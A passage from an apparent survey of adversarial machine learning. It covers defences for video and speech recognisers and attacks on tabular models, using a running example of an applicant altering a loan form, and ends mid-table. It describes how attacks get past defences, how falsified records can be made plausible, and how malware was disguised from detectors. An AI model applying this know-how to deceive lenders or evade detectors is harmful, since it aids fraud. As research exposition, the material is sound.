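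Hwang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks*, defended video classifiers by shuffling the frames. They took 1,900 Kinetics-400 videos that four convolutional classifiers labelled correctly, and replaced each video with copies of a single frame. The classifiers recognised between 62 and 69 percent of these motionless clips, mostly from objects and backgrounds. Shuffling therefore does limited harm to a clean video, but it can separate a perturbation from the frames it was built for.

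A gradient attack that could change each pixel value by up to 4 out of 255 reduced accuracy from 100 percent to between 0.3 and 8.3 percent, depending on the classifier. Shuffling the attacked videos' frames, whether in small groups or across the whole clip, raised accuracy above 50 percent for three of the four classifiers. I3D and SlowFast classified the shuffled attacked videos about as accurately as shuffled clean ones. The fourth classifier, X3D, recovered less.

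The attack in this experiment did not account for the shuffling. Hwang and colleagues also tested a perturbation that was identical in every frame, though on unshuffled videos. It was weaker than the normal attack but still reduced accuracy to between 8 and 28 percent. Shuffling does not change such a perturbation, which may therefore get around the defence. An attacker could also optimise a perturbation over many random frame orders.

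Shuffling also suits only videos that a model can recognise without motion. Frames of a horse in a stable yard suggest riding in any order. Hwang and colleagues made artificial videos in which only the direction of movement distinguished eight classes. On these, full shuffling lowered a classifier's accuracy to 28.7 percent, compared with 12.5 percent by chance. Shuffling would be a poor choice for hand gestures, because "sliding hand left" and "sliding hand right" may contain almost the same frames.

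### Transforming a recording and checking the transcript

A small perturbation is often fragile, so a defender can alter the recording slightly and see whether the transcript changes. In *WaveGuard*, Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021) flagged a recording x as adversarial if

$$d\big(C(x),\, C(g(x))\big) > t$$

where C is the recogniser, g is the transformation, d is the share of characters that differ between the two transcripts and t is a threshold. They tried lowering the sampling rate and restoring it, rounding the samples to 6 bits, and weakening very low and very high frequencies.

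Two other transformations rebuild the recording from a description of how it sounds. One reduces it to a Mel spectrogram, which gives the energy in 80 bands spaced roughly as people perceive pitch, and then estimates a waveform from those energies. The other, linear predictive coding (LPC), describes speech as a simple sound source shaped by the vocal tract. It keeps the vocal tract's shaping but generates a new source from random noise.

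All five worked well against attacks that ignored the defence. They classified at least 98.5 percent of recordings correctly when tested on Carlini and Wagner's attack. They also detected at least 95 percent of Qin and colleagues' robust clips, even though training on random rooms had made those clips less fragile. Universal perturbations were harder to detect, with accuracies of 83 to 92 percent, because they garble the original words instead of imposing a different sentence.

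The adaptive attack had to make both the original and the transformed recording produce the target sentence. It minimised the recogniser's loss on both, with a limit on the largest change to any sample:

| Transformation | Limit on the change | Average largest change | Detector's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 81 | – |
| Lower sampling rate | 500 | 342 | 0.31 |
| Rounding | 500 | 215 | 0.11 |
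| Filtering | 500 | 92 | 0.45 |
| Mel spectrogram | 500 | 500 | 0.97 |
| LPC | 500 | 500 | 0.94 |
| Mel spectrogram | 4,000 | 2,461 | 0.48 |
| LPC | 4,000 | 2,167 | 0.21 |

The simple transformations failed completely, with an AUC below 0.5, which means that attacked clips looked more consistent than clean ones. Yang and colleagues had also broken simple transformations, with success rates of at least 90 percent. Defeating the Mel and LPC versions required a perturbation more than 25 times larger than attacking an undefended DeepSpeech did, and its peak was about 15 to 17 dB below the recording's peak.

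Hussain and colleagues conclude that such noise is clearly audible. That is plausible at this level, but they infer it from loudness, and their attack did not try to hide the noise under the speech. The result fits the idea behind Dompteur, because both transformations discard much of what a listener does not need, so an attacker has to change what remains. The defence takes a moderate amount of extra time. Rebuilding a recording from its Mel spectrogram took about 0.6 seconds, while DeepSpeech took 2.5 seconds to transcribe it, and a system can run the two transcriptions in parallel.

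Detecting an attack does not recover the correct words. The transformations often restored something close to the original transcript when applied to Qin and colleagues' masked attack, but they usually produced nonsense when applied to the robust version. A voice assistant can reject a suspicious command, but a transcription service may still need the speaker's actual words.

### Regenerating the input with a diffusion model

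Purification aims to recover the clean input. It often uses a diffusion model, a neural network trained to turn noise into realistic data by removing a little noise at a time. *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023) introduced AudioPure, which adds a small amount of random noise to a recording to mask the perturbation. A diffusion model then removes the noise, and an ordinary classifier processes the result without retraining.

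Purification must add enough noise to disrupt the perturbation without destroying the speech. *Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defenses in Speaker Embedding based Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech System* (2024) shows this trade-off for systems that imitate a voice from a short sample. Purifying the adversarial samples lowered the success rate of one attack from 99.5 to 0.4 percent and of another from 100 to 2.3 percent. With more purification steps, however, even normal recordings sounded less and less like the original speaker. The paper therefore adds a detector, so that only suspicious recordings need purification. The detector recognised every sample from the types of attack it was trained on, but this is little evidence of how well it would recognise new types.

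*Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) describes a recent method that chooses a noise level for each input instead of using one level for all. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that AudioPure handles single-word commands and that a later system, WavePurifier, extends the approach to longer speech. The same paper also warns that a purifier built for speech recognition preserves the words but may remove the faint traces that a detector uses to recognise synthetic speech. Whether something can be removed without harm therefore depends on the task as well as on what people can hear.

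*VideoPure* (2025) describes itself as the first diffusion-based purification framework for video. Image purifiers are slow and less effective on video because of the added time dimension. VideoPure gives the classifier several intermediate versions of the cleaned clip and combines the results by voting. It reports better overall protection against various attacks than other purification methods.

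A purifier is harder to attack adaptively than rounding, because the attacker has to calculate gradients through many random steps, but this does not prove that it is robust. The voice-imitation results come from purifying finished adversarial samples, and an attacker who optimised through the purifier might do much better.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training has held up better than most defences for images, but it takes a lot of computation for speech and video. With a ten-step attack, each training step takes about eleven passes through the model instead of one. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, note that strong attacks on speech take much longer to compute than attacks on image classifiers. An earlier team therefore trained a recogniser with the fast gradient sign method, which gives much less protection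 than training with projected gradient descent.

The constraint used in adversarial training also limits which perturbations the model learns to resist. Training a video classifier on changes of up to 4 out of 255 per pixel excludes Pony and colleagues' universal flicker, which shifts the colour of whole frames by about 40. A recogniser trained on uniformly quiet noise is unlikely to learn to resist a perturbation that is loud wherever the speech masks it. This may also be why the generated recordings in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* fooled adversarially trained versions of Whisper, since that attack is not limited to the kind of noise used to train them.

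### What randomised smoothing guarantees

Adversarial training offers no proof that a stronger attack will fail. Randomised smoothing can, for a classifier and a limited set of perturbations. It classifies many copies of the input, each with different random noise, and returns the most common label:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_k\; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\eta)=k\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

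Here f is the original classifier, g is the smoothed one, and σ is the strength of the noise. The noise is drawn independently for each number in the input. A perturbation much smaller than the noise hardly changes the distribution of noisy inputs, so it hardly changes the vote.

Cohen and colleagues turned this into a certificate in 2019. If the winning label has a probability of at least p, and p is above one half, no perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm below

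$$R = \sigma\, z(p)$$

can change the output. The number z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, for example 1.28 for 0.9 and 3.09 for 0.999. The certificate covers every attack within that distance, including ones nobody has invented. In practice, the defender estimates p from a sample of noisy copies, so there is a small chance that the certificate is wrong. It also promises only that the label stays the same, not that it is correct.

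Suppose a classifier of spoken commands receives one second of audio, with 16,000 samples between −1 and 1. With σ at 0.01 and p at 0.999, R is about 0.031. On the 16-bit scale used above, an attacker within this limit could change every sample by 8, or a single sample by about 1,000. The two changes are equally large in $\ell_2$ norm, but the first would probably be inaudible, while the second could cause an audible click in a pause.

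The certificate also does not cover the much larger perturbations that a masking threshold permits under loud speech. Schönherr and colleagues' hidden attacks had a signal-to-noise ratio of around 20 dB, so the perturbation's $\ell_2$ norm was about a tenth of the recording's. To certify a one-second clip against a perturbation that large, with p still at 0.999, the defender would have to add noise with about 17 times as much energy as the speech, which is too much for any recogniser to transcribe it. A five-second clip would need noise with more than 80 times the energy of the speech, because the noise affects every sample but R does not grow with the number of samples.

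Shaping the noise to match human hearing could narrow this gap. Olivier and Raj mention earlier work that adapted the noise to masking-based attacks. But the masking threshold depends on the recording, and the defender has only the version the attacker altered.

### Smoothing a speech recogniser

Transcription poses another problem, because there are too many possible sentences for a vote among whole transcripts to work. With noise 15 dB below the speech, Olivier and Raj found that 100 noisy copies typically produced 100 different transcripts. They instead used ROVER, a 1997 method for combining the output of several recognisers, which aligns the transcripts and chooses the most common word at each position. This makes voting practical, but the certificate does not apply to the result, because it covers the most probable complete output, not a sentence assembled word by word.

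The recogniser also had to cope with the added noise. Adding noise with σ at 0.02 raised DeepSpeech2's word error rate on clean recordings from 9.7 to 63 percent. Retraining with such noise lowered it to 16 percent, and voting over 16 noisy copies of each recording lowered it to 12 percent. For a second recogniser, based on a transformer, a standard speech enhancement filter removed some of the noise in place of retraining. With the filter and voting, the error rate was 15 percent, compared with 5.7 percent without the defence.

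Olivier and Raj attacked the defended recognisers with full knowledge of the defence. They averaged the gradient over 16 random draws and treated the enhancement filter as if it left the recording unchanged. Against the best version of the defence, the attacks needed perturbations ten times larger to produce even part of the target sentence. Untargeted attacks with the same amount of noise caused 30 to 50 percent fewer word errors than they did on the undefended model.

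They describe their strongest defence as robust to all attacks that use inaudible noise. They base this on the signal-to-noise ratio, and considered separate results for the masked attack unnecessary because masking does not reduce the amount of noise needed. But Schönherr and colleagues' listening tests showed that masking changes how much noise an attacker can hide. A listening test with successful attacks on the smoothed recogniser would have supported the claim better.

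### Fewer tests for video, especially filmed scenes

Speech defences have faced more demanding tests than video defences. Dompteur, WaveGuard, and Olivier and Raj's recogniser were all tested against adaptive attacks with full knowledge of the defence, and an independent attack broke the temporal check. These experiments used Kaldi, the DeepSpeech family and a transformer that predates Whisper, so their numbers may not apply to current systems. There is less evidence on video defences. Hwang and colleagues believed in 2021 that theirs was the first defence specific to action recognition, although Xiao and Jia's work was earlier, and *VideoPure* still described research on video defences as limited in 2025.

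Smoothing certificates are even less useful for video than for speech. An input clip for I3D has about 13.5 million pixel values. Pony and colleagues' flicker attack changed them by about 1 percent of the full range on average, which gives an $\ell_2$ norm of at least 37 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Even with very strong smoothing noise (σ = 0.5) and p = 0.999, the certificate covers only perturbations with an $\ell_2$ norm up to about 1.5.

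The video results above come from altered files. In a filmed scene, the attacker's change is part of what the camera records, which removes much of what these defences exploit. A printed shirt moves with its wearer, so neighbouring frames predict it as well as they predict any other shirt, and shuffling the frames does not remove it. A purifier would have to replace a pattern that is really in the scene without erasing harmless ones. A lamp that changes colour slowly could pass a consistency check, because ordinary light varies too. Shuffling might disrupt the lamp's pattern, but the attacker could train the pattern on shuffled clips, as Pony and colleagues trained theirs to work from any starting point.

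Defences that look for the conspicuous pattern of a printed patch are better suited to filmed scenes, because the attacker often cannot make the pattern small or faint. But *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* describes one outfit that defeats several defences. These detectors also have to avoid flagging the many ordinary shirts with bold patterns.

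## What imperceptible can mean for a row of a table

People can miss a small change to a recording or a video because they take it in as a whole. A row of a table often has only about a dozen values, which people can read one by one. For example, a woman applies for a loan with a form that says she is 34 and employed, earns €40,000 a year and spends €30,000. She has lived at her address for 3 years and owes €12,000, of which €9,000 is a car loan and €3,000 is credit card debt. A model rejects her application, and she wants to alter the form so that the model accepts it.

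### Units, categories and readable values

Pixels all measure brightness, but on the loan form a change of 1 could mean one euro or one year. Researchers often rescale numerical columns to run from 0 to 1, but then the size of a change depends on the range of each column instead of its units. If incomes range from 0 to €200,000 and times at an address from 0 to 40 years, an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.3 lets the applicant add €60,000 to her income and 12 years to her time at the address. A loan officer might react very differently to the two changes.

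Researchers commonly include categories in a norm by using one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column, containing 1 if the category applies and 0 if it does not. Changing "employed" to "self-employed" then has the same norm as changing it to "unemployed", because each changes two entries by 1, although the second change matters far more to a bank.

He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* that people notice changes to a table more easily than changes to an image. They illustrate this with a patient's record before and after an attack, where the differences are obvious. But a loan officer sees only the form that the applicant submits, and an income of €45,000 does not look altered to someone who never saw the original €40,000. The officer will become suspicious only if a value is odd or contradicts another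 value or a document such as a payslip. An altered row therefore has to be plausible rather than indistinguishable from the original.

It is also harder to tell whether the correct answer has stayed the same. People can still recognize a dog in an altered photograph, but nobody can tell from a form whether a borrower will repay. If an applicant lies about her income, her finances and the correct decision stay the same, but if she finds a better-paid job, the model may be right to accept her.

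### Hiding changes in columns that an expert ignores

Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, considered a bank customer who gives false information to get a loan. They assumed that an expert who reviews the application checks the most important columns, such as income, more thoroughly than the rest. Their attack, LowProFool, therefore penalises changes to important columns more heavily:

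$$\min_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta,\,t) + \lambda\,\|v\odot\delta\|_2, \qquad \|v\odot\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{j}(v_j\,\delta_j)^2}$$

Here t is the decision the attacker wants, L is the model's loss for that decision, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The weight $v_j$ is the importance of column j. To calculate the weights, Ballet and colleagues took the absolute value of the correlation between each column and the outcome, then scaled the vector of weights to length 1.

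Suppose income has a correlation of 0.48 with repayment and time at the address has a correlation of 0.14. The scaled weights are 0.96 and 0.28. Suppose also that the model would accept the applicant if she added either 0.1 to her scaled income (€20,000) or 0.3 to her scaled time at the address (12 years, for a total of 15). By the ordinary norm, the income change is one third the size of the address change. The weighted norm is 0.96 × 0.1 = 0.096 for income and 0.28 × 0.3 = 0.084 for the address, so the address change counts as less perceptible.

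The attack benefits here because income has about 3.4 times the weight of time at the address but only three times the effect on the model. If the two ratios were equal, both changes would have the same weighted norm, and the applicant would gain nothing by leaving her income alone.

Ballet and colleagues tested LowProFool on neural networks trained on four sets of credit data, using 250 test rows from each set. They compared it with DeepFool, an image attack that searches for the smallest $\ell_2$ change that moves an input across the model's decision boundary.

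| Dataset | Success, LowProFool | Success, DeepFool | Weighted norm, LowProFool | Weighted norm, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 94% | 100% | 0.039 | 0.076 |
| Default Credit Card | 86% | 99.6% | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Australian Credit | 97% | 100% | 0.210 | 0.263 |
| Lending Club | 94% | 99.6% | 0.014 | 0.024 |

LowProFool's changes were on average 1.7 times larger than DeepFool's by the ordinary norm but smaller by the weighted one. An attacker can therefore often avoid the columns with high weights, though with somewhat less success. This does not show that the changes are harder to notice, because LowProFool directly minimises the weighted norm. On the Australian data, the average weighted change was also about four times the distance between an applicant and the most similar other applicant, so the altered form would resemble some other person's form more than the applicant's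 own.

Ballet and colleagues dropped categories without a natural order and treated whole numbers as continuous, so their results leave out much of what a real form contains. They kept each value within the range found in the data, which rules out a negative age but allows 2.4 existing loans.

The premise has two parts, one of which is that an attacker can leave the important columns mostly unchanged. He et al. ran LowProFool on medical records, against a logistic regression model that predicts diabetes mainly from blood glucose and body mass index (BMI). In one record, the attack made its most conspicuous changes in the two columns it should have avoided, raising glucose from 86 to 199 and BMI from 30.2 to 67.1. DeepFool, which doesn't weight the columns, raised them only to 159.5 and 49. He et al. show just two such records, and different settings might have worked better. But if a model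 relies mainly on two columns, changing the others may not be enough to change its decision.

The other part is that experts check the columns that correlate most with the outcome. Ballet and colleagues chose correlation for its simplicity, without asking any loan officers, and acknowledged that other models of an expert are possible. An officer might instead check the columns the bank has documents for. Correlation can also miss important columns. If both the youngest and the oldest applicants often default, for example, age may have a correlation near zero even if every officer checks it.

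### Seven properties of an inconspicuous change

He et al. considered a single measure of imperceptibility insufficient and proposed seven properties. They defined formulas for four of them and judged the other three by examining examples.

| Property | How He and colleagues assess it | A change to the loan form that does badly |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | $\lVert\delta\rVert_p$ | Raising income from €40,000 to €100,000 |
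| Sparsity | $\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\delta_i \neq 0]$ | Small edits to every column |
| Deviation | $\sqrt{\delta\,V^{-1}\delta^{T}}$ | Reporting more income but less spending |
| Sensitivity | $\sum_i \lvert\delta_i\rvert / \sigma_i$ | Adding a third loan when almost everyone has one or two |
| Immutability | Examples | Changing the applicant's age |
| Feasibility | Examples | Giving an age of 200 |
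| Interdependency | Examples | Lowering total debt but not the two debts that make it up |

Proximity is the usual norm of the change, and sparsity is the number of changed columns. Sensitivity is the sum of the changes to numerical columns, each divided by that column's standard deviation $\sigma_i$. For example, an extra €5,000 of income adds 0.5 to the sum if incomes have a standard deviation of €10,000, while one more loan adds 2 if the number of loans has a standard deviation of 0.5.

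Deviation is the Mahalanobis distance, which also accounts for how columns vary together. The covariance matrix V records this for every pair of columns. Suppose the applicant's income of €40,000 and spending of €30,000 are both average, with standard deviations of €10,000 and €6,000 and a correlation of 0.95. She could raise her income to €45,000 and either raise her spending to €33,000 or lower it to €27,000. Each column changes by half a standard deviation in both cases, so proximity, sparsity and sensitivity are the same.

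For two columns measured in standard deviations, with changes a and b and correlation ρ, the Mahalanobis distance is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a^2 - 2\rho ab + b^2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

The distance is 0.51 when a = b = 0.5, but 3.16 when a = 0.5 and b = −0.5. If both columns follow a normal distribution, only 5 percent of genuine applicants are more than 2.45 from the average, so the second form is an outlier although neither value is unusual on its own. An officer might also question why someone with an above-average income spends so little.

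The properties can conflict. The applicant can't lower her total debt by €4,000 without also lowering one of the two debts that make it up, so respecting interdependency makes sparsity worse. An attack that changed only the total would do better on sparsity, but adding up the two debts would show that the total was wrong.

Immutability also mixes several concerns. He et al. include both features that cannot change, such as date of birth, and features that an attack should not change for ethical reasons, such as ethnic group in a loan decision. But an applicant can enter a false date of birth on a form, and a loan officer who hasn't seen the applicant's passport may not notice. Feasibility and interdependency are closer to rules that a computer can check, and some attacks enforce such rules while searching for an adversarial example.

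### Five attacks and their trade-off

He and colleagues tested five white-box attacks on logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a small neural network. The fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent could change any column by at most ε = 0.3. DeepFool, LowProFool and an image attack by Carlini and Wagner had no such limit but searched for small changes. The five datasets covered income, credit, reoffending, diabetes and breast cancer. LowProFool ran only on the last two, which have no categorical columns.

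The table gives success rates for the neural network on three of the datasets, with the average $\ell_2$ size of the changes in brackets.

| Attack | Adult (income) | German Credit | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 84.7% (0.57) | 76.6% (0.59) | 72.7% (0.79) |
| Projected gradient descent | 85.2% (0.57) | 78.7% (0.58) | 72.7% (0.80) |
| Carlini and Wagner | 45.2% (0.19) | 62.0% (0.44) | 71.9% (0.21) |
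| DeepFool | 84.5% (0.96) | 80.7% (1.13) | 72.7% (0.29) |
| LowProFool | – | – | 72.7% (0.60) |

On breast cancer records, every attack except Carlini and Wagner's succeeded at least 96 percent of the time against every model. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded less than 30 percent of the time against the support vector machine on every dataset. Against the other two models, it usually made the smallest changes and did best on deviation and sensitivity.

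He and colleagues conclude that an attack has to trade effectiveness against imperceptibility. The Adult results fit this conclusion, since Carlini and Wagner's attack made much smaller changes but succeeded about half as often. On the diabetes records, however, the same attack was almost as successful as the others, and its changes were about a quarter the size of those made by projected gradient descent. Carlini and Wagner's attack also ran for only ten iterations, and might have succeeded more often with a longer search. The two limited attacks tend to use their whole budget even when a smaller change would work, so their changes are conspicuous partly because the budget was set at 0.3.

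They also found that successful changes by the three unlimited attacks were larger than unsuccessful ones. This may be due to how they counted successes rather than to a trade-off. A changed row is a success if the model's output differs from the true label, and most success rates are close to the model's accuracy on unaltered data, which was 85.2, 79.0 and 75.3 percent for the three datasets in the table. With only two possible outputs, this would happen if the attacks reversed nearly every decision, because rows the model had originally got wrong would become right and count as failures. Such rows often lie near the decision boundary, where a small change is enough to reverse the decision.

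None of the attacks was sparse. They changed an average of between 7.4 and 8 of the eight columns in the diabetes data, and almost all 30 columns in the breast cancer data. On the three datasets with categorical columns, they mainly changed the numerical ones.

Only DeepFool changed columns that He and colleagues considered immutable. Against the neural network on the Adult data, it changed a person's race in 10 percent of rows, sex in 5 percent and marital status in 17 percent. The limited attacks left these values unchanged only because the columns were one-hot encoded, and a change of 0.3 cannot turn a 0 into a 1. In one reoffending record, DeepFool changed an 80-year-old with no earlier offences into an 18-year-old with 38, but left the age group at "greater than 45", so a clerk could see the error without the original record.

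Feasibility was harder to judge. He and colleagues call a BMI of 67.1 unrealistic, but LowProFool gave both records they show exactly this BMI and a glucose level of 199. The attack keeps values within the range of the data, so these are probably the highest values in the dataset. If so, a real patient had that BMI, so it is rare but possible.

### A benchmark on eleven datasets

*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to eleven datasets and four models, including two transformers designed for tables. It left out LowProFool and added the basic iterative method (projected gradient descent without the random start) and a random-noise baseline. It tested budgets from 0.01 to 1. On a physics dataset, the success of the three attacks with an $\ell_\infty$ limit levelled off at a budget of 0.07, far below the 0.3 of the earlier study, so one budget does not suit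 every table. Fooling the transformers generally took larger changes than fooling logistic regression, particularly on the Adult data.

*TabAttackBench* also turns deviation into an outlier rate, the share of changes whose Mahalanobis distance exceeds a statistical threshold. The ranges cover the four models:

| Dataset | Attacks with an $\ell_\infty$ limit | Carlini and Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
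| Adult | About 100% | 14–34% | 20–46% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 100% | 6–9% | 22–51% |
| Electricity | 60–88% | 2–9% | 12–39% |

On the breast cancer data, even Carlini and Wagner's attack and DeepFool had outlier rates between 67 and 93 percent. The paper suggests that these records lie close together, so a small change is enough to move one outside the normal range. If the same holds for loan data, how much the applicant could change her form without standing out would depend on how similar the other applicants are to one another.

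The outlier rate is based on the distance between the original row and the altered one, but its threshold describes how far a genuine row normally lies from the average. Two genuine rows can easily be that far apart. With two normally distributed columns and a 5 percent threshold, about 22 percent of random pairs would exceed it. An applicant whose spending was unusually high for her income could even make her form more ordinary with a change that counts as an outlier. The differences between attacks are still informative, but a rate of 100 percent does not mean that every altered row would look strange.

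The benchmark then combines proximity, sparsity, deviation and sensitivity into one score, where a lower value means a less perceptible change. In its ranking, DeepFool best balances success and imperceptibility. Carlini and Wagner's attack made small changes but often failed, while the attacks with an $\ell_\infty$ limit succeeded but made more perceptible changes. Random noise did badly on both success and imperceptibility.

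This ranking depends on a questionable average. The paper uses the harmonic mean for the score so that poor performance on one measure would have a noticeable effect. But the harmonic mean is most sensitive to low values, and here low values are good. An attack with values of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.01 has a harmonic mean of about 0.04, although it does badly on three of the four measures. Its ordinary mean would be 0.45. An applicant could therefore change every column by a lot and still get a good score if one of the four measures were very low.

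*TabAttackBench* also reports that projected gradient descent changed about half of the one-hot columns, while most other attacks left them nearly untouched. If the budget is too small to turn a 0 into a 1, the changed columns contain fractions. The applicant might be recorded as 0.7 employed and 0.3 unemployed, which is not a valid entry. Rounding the values would restore her original answer and might undo the attack.

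### Plausible rows and unchanged answers

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies that proposed 61 attacks. It lists eight practical requirements: an attack should succeed, run efficiently, work on other models, produce valid records, preserve the meaning of the record, look plausible, take defences into account, and be tested on suitable data.

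Their definitions separate two properties that a small norm is supposed to ensure together for images. A change preserves semantics if the record still means the same thing, and it is plausible if a person or expert would find the new record realistic. In a table, a small norm guarantees neither. If a loan applicant changes "employed" to "unemployed", she alters only one column and the form remains believable, but the bank would now be right to reject her. If she slightly raises her income, her actual risk category may stay the same, but the new figure may not fit her job or her declared expenses.

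Dyrmishi and colleagues also used titles and abstracts to identify what each study focused on. Twenty-three studies focused on feasibility, meaning whether the altered record obeys the rules of its domain. Four focused on efficiency, and only one, the LowProFool paper, explicitly examined plausibility. A study may deal with plausibility without mentioning it in the abstract, but these counts suggest that most of the work on realistic attacks has tried to make records valid, which a program can check, rather than believable to people.

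Researchers also disagree about which columns an attacker should change. The FIGA attack changes the columns that matter most for the prediction, the opposite of LowProFool's strategy. *TabAttackBench* notes that this lets the attacker change fewer columns. For the loan applicant, it could mean one large lie about income instead of several lies about things the bank may never check. Another group adapted three black-box attacks to fraud detection and, according to Dyrmishi and colleagues, used norms that reflect how likely a person is to inspect each column. This resembles LowProFool's approach, and its value also depends on knowing what people inspect.

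### What a loan officer would notice

Neither Ballet and colleagues nor He and colleagues, in their two studies, tested their measures on people. Unlike the listening tests for speech, their results therefore can't show how often an officer would question a form with a weighted norm of 0.039 or a Mahalanobis distance of 3.16. The seven properties are reasonable guesses about what makes a row suspicious, but without tests on people, nobody can say which matter most or justify giving four of them equal weight in a score.

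A study with loan officers would have to include more than the table. The measures above compare the altered row with the original or with other rows, but an officer may also have payslips and bank statements. If the applicant raises her income to €45,000 and her spending to €33,000, the change is small under all four formulas, but a payslip would still expose it. Adding 12 years to her time at the address is a much larger change, but it may go undetected if nobody asks for proof. For related reasons, some researchers have abandoned imperceptibility for tables and instead limit what a change costs the attacker.

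## Tabular attacks that must produce a valid record

Software can reject an altered loan application before a loan officer reads it, for example because the applicant's age is impossible or her debts do not add up to the stated total. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that quarantines any record that breaks a rule and returns a rejection to the sender. An attacker facing such a system needs a valid record, meaning one that obeys every rule, whether or not a person ever sees it.

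A valid record can still look suspicious. If a 19-year-old claims to earn €190,000, the form may pass every automatic check, but an officer will probably ask for a payslip. An invalid record can also look normal. Most people would overlook a total debt of €12,001 when the separate debts add up to €12,000, but a program would not. Two of He and colleagues' seven properties, feasibility and interdependency, concern validity. The attacks below build validity rules into the search for an adversarial example.

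### Real objects and the rows that describe them

In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) distinguish two spaces in which an attacker can work. The problem space contains the real objects a system judges, such as programs or web pages. The feature space contains the rows of numbers the model receives. A feature mapping φ turns an object z into a row x = φ(z), for example by counting the digits in a web page's address and the links on the page.

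An attacker who finds a successful change δ to the row still needs a real object that produces the new row. There may be none, since no web address can contain more digits than characters. Even if one exists, the attacker usually cannot run φ backwards to find it. Changing the object also tends to alter columns that the attacker did not mean to touch. If T stands for the changes to the object, the model receives

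$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta$$

where η contains these side effects.

Pierazzi and colleagues disguised malicious Android apps by copying in code from harmless ones. The copied code works only with the code it depends on, which adds further features to the app's row. These extra features can make the detector more or less likely to flag the app. The attack still evaded DREBIN, a well-known malware detector, and a hardened version of it, taking a few minutes per app on average.

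They prove that an attack on real objects can exist only if an attack on rows exists within the rules. The reverse holds if the attacker can produce every permitted row by changing the object. This is realistic for an image file, where the attacker can set each pixel separately, but it is rarely realistic for software. A success rate measured on rows can therefore overstate the threat.

Pierazzi and colleagues also ask whether the altered object still works as intended, whether it survives automatic clean-up such as the removal of unused code, and whether it looks plausible to someone who inspects it. Only the last of these resembles imperceptibility. They consider a limit on the size of δ less relevant to attacks on real objects.

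### Writing down the rules

Attacks in the problem space need different tools for apps, web pages and network traffic. Many researchers therefore work on rows and write down the domain constraints that every genuine row obeys. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, designed a general language for this purpose. It covers four kinds of constraint:

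| Constraint | What it fixes | Example for a loan |
|---|---|---|
| Immutability | Columns the attacker cannot change | The lender sets the interest rate |
| Bounds | The lowest and highest value of a column | The amount is between $1,000 and $40,000 |
| Type | Whether a column holds continuous numbers, whole numbers or categories | The number of accounts is a whole number |
| Relation | How columns depend on one another | Open accounts cannot outnumber total accounts |

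The grammar builds each constraint ω from numerical expressions e, with a vertical bar between the alternatives:

$$\omega:\quad e \bowtie e' \;\;\big|\;\; f \in \{e_1,\dots,e_k\} \;\;\big|\;\; \omega' \text{ and } \omega'' \;\;\big|\;\; \omega' \text{ or } \omega''$$

$$e:\quad f \;\;\big|\;\; x_f \;\;\big|\;\; c \;\;\big|\;\; e' \circ e''$$

An expression can be a column f, the column's original value $x_f$, a constant c, or a combination of these by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division (∘). A constraint can compare two expressions using <, ≤, =, ≠, ≥ or > (⋈), require a column to take a value from a list, or join two other constraints. An if-then rule also fits this grammar, because "if a > 0 then b > 0" is the same as "a ≤ 0 or b > 0". Because expressions can include $x_f$, a constraint can allow an attacker to raise a value but not lower it.

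Relations are the hardest constraints to satisfy. A loan of amount L, with a monthly interest rate R and a term of T months, has the monthly instalment

$$I = \frac{L\,R\,(1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T-1}$$

A $10,000 loan at 1 percent a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of $332.14. If an attacker changes only the term, to 60 months, the record still lists $332.14, but the formula now gives $222.44. The attacker must therefore change the instalment as well to keep the record valid.

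This formula comes from LCLD, a dataset of loans from the US company Lending Club. Simonetto and colleagues identified 19 immutable columns and ten relations in it. Their botnet dataset describes a university's network traffic, including traffic from hijacked computers, and has 756 columns and 360 relations. One of its rules limits packets to 1,500 bytes.

### Penalising broken rules

Simonetto and colleagues turned each rule into a penalty that is zero when the record obeys it and grows with the size of the violation. If two expressions must be equal, the penalty is the absolute difference between them. The 60-month loan with the old instalment has a penalty of |332.14 − 222.44| = 109.70 before any rescaling of the columns. If A must be at most B, the penalty is A − B when that is positive and zero otherwise. For two rules joined by "and", the penalty is the sum of their penalties, and for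 "or" it is the smaller of the two.

Constrained projected gradient descent (CPGD) subtracts the penalties from the loss that the attacker maximises:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\; L(\theta,x+\delta,y) - \sum_{\omega}\mathrm{penalty}(x+\delta,\omega)$$

Each step is meant to push the model towards an error and the record towards validity. The 2021 study compared CPGD with ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD), with PGD followed by a mathematical solver that searches for a valid record nearby, and with the search method MOEVA. The table gives the share of original records for which each attack on a neural network produced a valid record, a model error, or both at once.

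| Attack | Loans: valid | Loans: error | Loans: both | Botnet: valid | Botnet: error | Botnet: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
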